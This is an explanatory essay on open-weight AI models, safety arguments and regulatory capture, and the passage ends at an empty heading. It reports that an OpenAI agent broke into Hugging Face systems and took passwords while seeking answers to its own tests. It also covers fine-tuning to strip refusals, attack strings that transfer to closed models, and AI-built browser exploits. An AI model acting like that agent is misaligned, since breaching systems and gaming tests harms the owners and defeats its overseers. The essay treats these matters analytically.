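# Do open-source AI developers neglect safety, and does safety regulation entrench large companies?

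## What open AI models are and what the two claims say

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on AI models. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. From then on, the weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

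Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model only through a service, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Critics of open release claim that developers who publish their models do not care about safety. Critics of regulation claim that safety rules shut out open developers by raising costs to a level that only large, well-funded companies can afford.

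### Open weights and open source

In public debate, "open source" often means any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires more. Developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

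Few well-known models meet the definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, list Pythia, GPT-J and OLMo as examples of open-source AI, and the far more famous Llama and Mixtral as models that do not comply. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. This has some bearing on safety, because outsiders who have only the weights can test and change a model but cannot see what it was trained on.

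People usually change an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, and someone else might fine-tune one to stop refusing requests for malware.

### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a closed service can have several layers of them. Suppose a user asks for that malware. A filter on the developer's servers can block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because the developer trained it to. A second filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also log the exchange, close the account and fix the weakness the user exploited.

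The trained refusal is the only one of these safeguards contained in the weights. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model at home avoids the filters, the logs and the threat of a closed account, and can also remove the refusal by fine-tuning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed developer Anthropic, said in a statement the company published in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open-weight models, and that nobody can withdraw weights after release. The companies behind an open letter in favour of open weights that same month also acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The two sides disagree about how much these risks matter and what to do about them.

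But many users of open-weight models never download them and instead use them through a hosting company, which can add its own filters and logging. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but its traffic shows that an open-weight model does not necessarily run unsupervised on someone's own machine.

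### Who releases weights

"Open" often describes a release better than it describes a company, because the same company may release the weights of some models and not others. Some of the largest companies in the world release weights, including Meta (the Llama models), Alibaba (Qwen), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Amazon (Ergo). OpenAI and Google mostly sell closed models but have published the weights of some. Meta and Alibaba also keep some models closed. Data compiled in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark, launched that April, as available only through a service.

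Other developers, such as Mistral in France and Moonshot, the Beijing maker of the Kimi models, rely largely on venture capital. In *Kimi K3*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that Moonshot was going "toe to toe with Anthropic and OpenAI with far, far fewer resources". Moonshot still needed resources beyond any hobbyist's to train Kimi K3, which was the largest open-weight model in the world when it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

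Non-profits and public bodies work on yet another scale. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, makes OLMo, and EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers, made Pythia and GPT-J. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. These developers come closest to open source in the strict sense. Individuals almost never train a large model from scratch. They fine-tune weights that someone else has published and post the result.

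A rule that Alibaba could comply with by hiring another team of lawyers might force EleutherAI to stop its work. A rule that applies only to whoever originally trained a model would not cover an individual who fine-tunes it, even if that person removed the safeguards.

### How close open models are to the frontier

How much the two claims matter depends on what downloadable models can do. In late 2026 the most capable models on the market, the frontier models, are closed. Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the top model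 on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next open release, and it was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November.

Using its own index, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, on its *Open-weight models* page, was about three months in October 2025. "Three to six months" is therefore a fair short answer, but the figure depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen.

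The two kinds of measurement also disagree about when the gap was smallest. The 17-benchmark analysis puts that point around January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release, and Meta's Llama 3.1, released the previous summer, only 71 days behind. All of these comparisons leave out closed models that laboratories have built but not released, so the real gap is probably longer.

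For safety, the relevant gap is in dangerous skills, and the best evidence on that gap concerns hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, measured a newer model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The tests differ, so the 6-to-7-month figure does not mean that the gap has widened again. If lags of this size persist, within a year a downloaded model will be able to do most of what a closed model can do for an attacker today, without any of the closed service's safeguards.

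### How the two accusations became linked

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI then published progressively larger versions, leaving time between them to weigh risks and benefits. Howard (2019) quickly warned in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that a foreign power could easily spend the $100,000 or so needed to train a copy, while small organisations could not and would lack the same tool for defence. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI published the full weights that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, although a partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In February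 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within days they were on a file-sharing network. That June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, accused Meta of acting "without much discernable forethought, preparation, or safeguards", in a letter published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023). They also worried that centralised AI "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms".

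In November 2023, shortly after President Biden ordered federal scrutiny of models above a compute threshold (an amount of training computation, in this case 10<sup>26</sup> operations), Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied to the common complaint that such rules would serve only the biggest companies. The same dispute arose in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest models, which the governor vetoed. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Roll Call that the bill's wording would probably have shut out everyone building on open source, from Meta to academics and non-profits. DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025 and rivalled OpenAI's o1 model at a thirtieth of the cost, by Epoch AI's estimate. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models that the Trump administration considered action against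 Chinese open models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By then each side was questioning the other's motives, and Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted open models banned to protect its business.

### What each accusation could mean

Both accusations are too loose to test as they stand. "Ignores safety" has at least three meanings:

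- Open developers do not care. This is about motive, and it is the hardest version to check from outside. The best evidence would be what a developer does when safety is expensive, for instance whether it has ever held back a model because of a bad test result.
- Open developers do too little. Here the evidence is conduct: which dangers they test for before release, what they publish, how well the model refuses. The senators' complaint about Llama was mostly of this kind. So was the charge in September 2026 by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that Z.ai had released its model "without meaningful safeguards". They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to look for independent tests but not to dismiss theirs.
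- Nothing open developers do can work, because anyone with the weights can undo it. This is a technical claim, and it would hold against the most conscientious developer alive. Researchers can test it by trying to strip the safeguards out.

If the technical claim is right, how carefully a developer builds safeguards makes little difference, and the important decision is whether to release a given model at all. That decision depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a released model adds beyond what closed models, earlier models and other tools already make possible. A model with no safeguards may add almost no risk if it is weak or if equally capable models are already on the internet.

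The claim that regulation "entrenches large companies" is just as loose. The mildest version is that complying with a rule takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. Compliance costs include staff, testing, documents, legal advice and delay. If these came to $1 million for one model, for example, they would take a tenth of a non-profit's $10 million budget, but only 0.01% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI. That difference would not show that any developer had left the market or stayed out of it. Showing that would require counting new developers and releases before and after the rule, and comparing them with the numbers in places that have no such rule.

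Incumbents, the companies already established in a market, might gain market share because of a rule or because they own the chips and data centres. To show that the rule entrenches them, one has to separate these two causes and show that the gain lasts.

The accusation of intent is separate from all of these. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speak of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve an industry or part of it at the public's expense. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. But a legislator can write a rule that entrenches incumbents by accident, and a company can lobby for a self-serving rule and gain nothing from it. Lobbying records are relevant to intent, and market data to effect.

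It also matters whom a rule disadvantages. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would affect Meta and Alibaba before it affected EleutherAI, and would help closed laboratories of any size. A fixed fee for every new model, open or closed, would instead hurt small developers, including non-profits and start-ups with closed models, while Meta could pay it.

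## The case that open release neglects safety

The most careful version of this case starts from the fact that a developer cannot undo the decision to publish a model's weights, and that the decision affects everyone else. It does not depend on anyone's motives.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says, "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button." A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release can publish a corrected model but cannot make anyone switch to it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains that many users would not switch, because people often fail to update even ordinary software when the update protects them. A safety update to an AI model also often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

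The developer also cannot see how people use or fine-tune a model they have downloaded. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, the developer can inspect the training data. A licence can forbid harmful uses of an open model, but breaches are hard to detect, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

Safeguards do not hold up well once a model is openly released. Seger and colleagues report that users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Removing a trained refusal takes more work, but one person can do it and share the result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss,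 the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Researchers are still testing whether sturdier safeguards could resist removal.

Releasing a model also spares others the expense of training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

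Developers get benefits from open release, such as wider adoption and free improvements from outsiders, while the harm falls mostly on people who are neither the developer nor its users. In a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pointed out that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic fakes of real women, who had no say in its release. The harm can also reach other companies' models. In 2023 researchers used open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

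A developer who releases a highly capable model accepts a risk on everyone's behalf, and nobody can undo the release if it turns out badly. Özcan and colleagues argue that without substantial progress on safeguards and standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

### Does release help attackers more than defenders?

Everything above could be true and release might still be worthwhile if open weights helped defenders more than attackers. Publishing software's source code usually does help defenders more, because attackers can often find a bug without seeing the code, while publication brings in many more people to fix it. The fix usually takes little work and removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

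Seger and colleagues, using a framework from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, think highly capable AI models differ on most of these points. Developers do not understand the models' inner workings well, so they may struggle to find the cause of a flaw. Their fixes are often partial and may not reach copies already in use. Some misuse also calls for changes outside the model, such as in how banks verify callers. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness tilts the balance towards attackers, but say the balance will vary from model to model.

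The strongest example is biology. In the July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years in the best case, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. It is less clear whether broad access favours attackers in hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair their own weaknesses. Amodei did not claim to know which side broad access favours in general. He objected that the companies behind that month's open letter treated it as settled that defenders benefit more, and he wanted to use testing before release to decide the question.

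### How far the critics go

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, criticizes open release more strongly than most. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he warned that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid, and that bad actors could fine-tune a large model if they had its weights. "People are now releasing weights of large models, which I think is crazy," he said. The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* quotes him comparing the practice to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain. His argument is about large models, so it gives no reason to stop a university from publishing a small one.

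Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has been more ambivalent. In July 2024, he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that openness might well be doing safety more good than harm at the time, because it let academics study models that did not yet seem powerful enough for catastrophe. His objection concerned future models that might be too dangerous to publish, and he asked whether company executives or elected governments should make that decision. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that his own research group relied on open-weight models and that they helped to share power, but that once such models have dangerous capabilities, "it is impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, also lists the benefits for research and innovation alongside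 the risks, and presents the combination as a problem for policymakers.

Seger and colleagues also objected only to releasing models above a certain level of danger. They wrote that open release had so far brought "substantial net benefits" for most software and AI, but that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release, "at least initially". By dangerous they meant able to cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society, for instance through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. In 2023 they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could do this.

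Developers have released much more capable weights since then. *Beyond the Binary*, from February 2026, acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning seems slightly too strong. Several years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models available in that time were safe, though little evidence that a much more capable model would be.

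Amodei's position also depends on capability. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He ranked misuse second among his worries, behind an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, whether or not it released the weights. He argued that barring US businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

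Anthropic's position invites suspicion because the company sells closed models and would gain if its open competitors had to stop. But Bengio, who has no such product to protect, makes the same points about removing safeguards and fixing released models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) raises a better objection. It noted that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, approving only of models without dangerous capabilities could soon mean opposing the best open models, and Amodei's statement did not say what should happen then.

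The same author expects serious misuse but declines to campaign against open weights, mostly for political reasons. He thinks governments will act quickly after a first, limited disaster, and that fighting for restrictions before then would use up goodwill that safety advocates need for other causes. This argument relies on the first disaster being limited, and he concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack in time to serve as a warning. He also says that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral, and that he knows of none that has made open weights the main focus of its activism.

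In another post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the author guesses that releasing models able to significantly help amateurs cause mass deaths would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Yet the author also thinks that open weights can reduce the larger risk of AI taking over, by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. The figure is one critic's personal estimate, so it is not strong evidence of how many people would die.

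### From risk to indifference

Hawley and Blumenthal came much closer than these critics to alleging that a developer did not care about safety. In the U.S. Senate letter, they wrote that Meta appeared to have "failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before giving researchers the first Llama model. They pointed to Meta's own documents, which described tests for bias but gave few details of other testing or of steps to prevent abuse. OpenAI had published much more about GPT-4. They also noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while Llama wrote it.

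Those are reasonable grounds for saying that Meta did too little, but weaker grounds for saying that it did not care. Meta had limited the download to researchers it approved, and after the leak it filed take-down requests to stop others from redistributing the weights, according to Paris, Guo and Moon's *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*. The senators were still asking what Meta had done, and their long list of questions included what risk assessments it had carried out. They also accepted that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access can help people develop safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg declined to comment, and Meta restated its commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*.

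The general argument against release has the same gap, since it concerns only what happens to weights after publication and who bears the harm. To conclude that the developer was indifferent, a critic must show either that it believed the danger was serious and released the weights anyway, or that it never tried to find out.

It is difficult to show that developers who release their models do not care about safety, because people who do care disagree about how dangerous release is. A developer who shared Bengio's view in 2024 could have published a model partly to help safety research. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. According to Özcan and colleagues, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. OpenAI judged this by its own standards, without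 outside oversight, so its conclusion may have been wrong or self-serving. But a company that did not care about the risk would have had little reason to run the test, except to protect its reputation.

A stronger charge is that some open developers never check whether their models are dangerous. Within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have tested the models privately and judged them safe, but no shared standard required them to publish the results, so outsiders could not tell. This is a fair reason to criticise individual developers, but not open developers in general, since OpenAI published its evaluations and its release was just as open.

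Paris and colleagues summarise some research on how individual contributors to open-source AI projects think about responsibility. Some feel responsible for their code and for harm that comes directly from faults in it. Others consider open-source software neutral and do not feel responsible for what someone else does with their work. This second attitude is closest to what the critics have in mind, but a person can hold it and still be quite worried about misuse.

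If releasing a system that could be misused showed indifference to safety, closed developers would be indifferent too. They also sell systems that some users will abuse, and third parties bear the harm there as well. Closed developers keep the ability to respond after release, which is a real safety advantage but doesn't show how much either group cares about safety.

### How the perception spreads

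The best available study offers only limited evidence that the press is the main source of the idea that open developers are reckless. Paris and colleagues collected 223 articles published between January 2020 and March 2025 in six newspapers: *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today*, France's *Le Monde* and the English-language *China Daily*. They kept any article with at least one sentence entirely about openness in AI. One researcher read them all and grouped the passages on openness into themes, covering how each article defined openness and which benefits and risks it mentioned.

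Of the 223 articles, 147 (66%) mentioned at least one benefit to society and 71 (32%) mentioned at least one risk, most often misuse. Fifty-nine articles, including some of those already counted, mentioned what companies stood to gain. *China Daily*'s coverage was positive throughout and never presented openness as a matter of debate.

Coverage of safety was less favorable to openness than these totals suggest. Only 28 articles mentioned that openness might improve security or safety, and journalists attributed 87% of such statements to someone's opinion, compared with 64% of statements about risk. Readers were therefore more likely to see the dangers of openness stated as fact than its safety benefits.

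The study also found considerable confusion about what developers release. Among 156 English-language articles, 146 used the term "open source" and only four used "open weight". When journalists across all six papers explained what openness meant, they mentioned source code 35 times and weights six times. Very few adapted their arguments to the type of AI or what it could do. Someone who learned about the subject from this coverage could easily apply a worry about the most powerful models to every open developer.

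This is still indirect evidence about the accusation. Paris and colleagues did not count how often journalists described developers as careless or measure what readers came to believe. They looked at few newspapers, and *China Daily* is not independent of the state. Their sample also stops more than a year before the arguments over Kimi K3. Coverage since then may be harsher. A CBS News headline from October 2026 reads *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In *GT investigates*, a report for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Gao and Huang (2026) complained that foreign coverage increasingly tied Chinese open models to security and ideology. They have an interest in saying so, and neither example establishes a trend.

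Commenting on the senators' letter, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that officials dislike open source because it is harder to control, and that some sellers of closed software would rather see a competitor disappear. These motives may explain why some people readily accept the accusation that open-source developers neglect safety, but they have no bearing on whether it is true.

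Polls suggest that American voters are wary of the open release of powerful AI models. For AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, YouGov surveyed 1,118 US voters online in September 2023. The poll found that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% were in favour and 30% took neither side. The institute left the word "weights" out of the question because it thought few respondents would know the term. TIME describes the institute as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development. In its report on a June 2024 poll by the institute, TIME wrote that voters may be broadly sceptical of open-source AI. It explained the term as releasing a model's "source code", the same confusion that Paris and colleagues found elsewhere.

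Respondents could oppose the release of powerful models because of the risk, without thinking that open developers are careless. The 2023 poll did ask voters about the motives of companies calling for strict safety controls. About 68% believed these companies were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31% believed they were acting out of self-interest.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Respondents may not have had open models in mind, but no developer can guarantee an off switch for a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

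In a Chinese poll, by contrast, about 90% of respondents agreed that American talk of a threat from Chinese models was about keeping control of AI rather than about security. The state broadcaster CGTN polled visitors to its foreign-language platforms in July 2026, and 4,717 people responded within a day (*CGTN-Umfrage*, 2026). The respondents came from a state broadcaster's audience and chose to take part, so the result is almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks.

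## The case that openness makes AI safer

Supporters of open release can accept much of what its critics say about weights. The main current statement of their view is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July that Meta, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. The signatories admit "real and distinct risks", but argue that closed models can also fail or be breached, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on closed models alone would make these problems worse.

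Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* made a similar case in 2023 and drew 1,821 signatures, including those of Meta's Yann LeCun and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The signatories too accepted that people can abuse open models, but wrote that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They concluded that on safety, "openness is an antidote, not a poison". They said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so signing did not commit anyone to publishing every model.

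Their case contains four separate arguments, about inspection, defence, reliability and power, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

### What outsiders can learn from weights

A researcher who uses a model through a service sees only its answers. With the weights, they can also watch the model's internal calculations, alter parts of it, retrain it, and repeat the experiment on the same model years later. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and their safety filters make some research impossible (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it needs weights for part of its safety research. Users of closed models benefit too, because closed developers frequently adopt safety practices that others worked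 out on open models (*International AI Safety Report 2025*).

Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that researchers also need the training data, because without it they cannot learn what a model knows or why it behaves harmfully. Most open releases fall well short of this standard. Ai2 compares fixes built on top of closed models to "band-aids", each covering one narrow behaviour. For example, a crude filter that looks for the word "kill" would block a question about killing the lights.

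The letter's signatories also cite open-source software, which runs most of the internet. They say its security shows that transparency can work better than obscurity. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes the same comparison. But programmers write source code for other people to read, and a reviewer can point to the faulty line. Nobody can find a flaw in a model by reading its billions of weights, so researchers have to run experiments, and may learn that the model misbehaves without learning why.

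Flaws in released weights are also harder to fix, since a correction may never reach the copies already in use. Publishing a flaw therefore helps the developer fix future models while helping attackers exploit existing copies.

Even in ordinary software, the comparison is less reassuring than it was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. An attack cost only about $1,000 in computing. Attackers could always study published fixes, but doing it quickly used to take much more skill.

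A developer can allow inspection without publishing a model by sharing its weights with selected researchers. But the first Llama model leaked after being shared this way, and a developer who chooses the inspectors can leave out its critics. These are good reasons to want some capable models that anyone can study. The case for publishing a model with dangerous skills is weaker, because researchers can do much of this work on less capable models, though some failures may appear only in the best ones.

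### Whether defenders need open models

The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, so that they can detect, simulate and respond to attacks. The best example came just before the letter, when an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and passwords, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff wanted AI to help them reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 of its actions.

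Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and Hugging Face did not have to send the stolen credentials to another company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that the intruder was an OpenAI system looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had given it.

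The newsletter piece *when guardrails go wrong* presents the episode as the opposite of the story closed laboratories tell, since a closed model carried out the attack and an open one helped the defence. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

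A closed provider could avoid much of the problem by verifying defenders and relaxing the filters for them. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, and had a head start on attackers, who did not yet have a comparable model. But a small firm that isn't selected gets no such help, and selected firms still have to send their evidence to another company.

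Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects defenders to have several advantages over attackers if everyone gets the same model. They far outnumber attackers, own more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He adds that for a few years AI has been able to help manipulate people, but it hasn't revolutionised what attackers do.

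Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk group, thinks speed matters more. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, he told The Next Web in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He was answering Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who had said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The two views are partly compatible, because a large software company has the advantages Saxe describes and a hospital mostly does not.

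Defenders would also rather have better tools than attackers, not just comparable ones. AISI explains that open models trail closed ones by months, which gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. Openly releasing the most capable model immediately would remove that time. But the delay is short. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a June warning from the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users.

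An early test came in the autumn of 2026. The weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month when Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed. In a second post, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but said he was nervous about it, and granted that "fine" might understate the disruption. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. To use the Firefox attack, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a particular website. A couple of months without a disaster is some evidence for his view, though attackers may need longer to adopt a new tool.

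The argument about defenders is weakest in biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years even in the best case. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model when the company tested it in 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The top models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Web searches are a poor source of troubleshooting help, though a test score does not show that an amateur could make a weapon.

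Howard anticipated this problem and suggested protecting the equipment. If people could use benchtop DNA printers to make a pathogen, he wrote, securing every printer would be "a big job", but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. That plan is sensible if someone secures the printers before a developer releases the model.

### Dependence on a few providers

When many organisations rely on one model, they share its failures. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put computers everywhere at risk because so many used the same chip designs. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three companies supply roughly 88% of the AI that US businesses build into their own products and systems through a provider's interface. Its author works for Reflection,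 which signed the July letter.

A service can also disappear for political reasons. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts how, on 12 June 2026, Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The White House responded by barring all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complex to apply user by user, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

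Someone who had downloaded a model would have lost nothing in a comparable case. The weights keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its prices or receives a government order. Nobody can take a released model back, which is the source of both this benefit and the critics' main complaint.

Three competing closed services already offer some protection if one fails, though less against an order that covers all of them. Open models are not automatically diverse. Thousands of fine-tuned versions can descend from a single parent and share its weaknesses, and the attack strings that researchers found on open models in 2023 also worked on closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues say only that customisation "may" make models' behaviour more varied. The argument for having a backup is stronger than the argument from diversity, but a backup does not require publishing the most capable model,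 since a hospital could keep its records system running on a weaker one.

### The danger of concentrated control

Howard wrote his 2023 essay against a proposal to license the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never cause harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the public from using the model directly. The public would get a restricted service, while people inside a few companies kept the full model and used it to build better ones. If AI became extremely powerful, these groups could dominate even governments. Everyone else with money or few scruples would try to train or steal a copy. Howard feared that this gap in power would lead to violence, as he thought large gaps usually had in the past.

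The same concern arises on a smaller scale when a closed developer decides alone what its model will discuss. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users of an open model can set different limits. Activists also have good reason to prefer a model that no company or ministry can switch off or monitor, although *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published by the *Journal of Democracy*, exaggerates when it calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism.

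Some critics of release share this worry. Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper that opposed releasing the most dangerous models. In October 2026 she said the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

But publishing weights spreads only part of the power. A company with vast data centres can run far more copies of a model than a university can, and Kapoor and colleagues think open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply computing and chips. Public access also depends on developers choosing to release their models.

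A more basic problem is that Howard's argument matters most if AI becomes extremely powerful, which is also when misuse would be most dangerous. He answers that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that, with good models, they could identify and counter threats together. This is plausible for fraud or propaganda, where many defenders can make up for a few attackers. It is much less plausible for an engineered virus, because one successful attack could kill millions of people, however many others had used the model well.

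### Measuring the added risk

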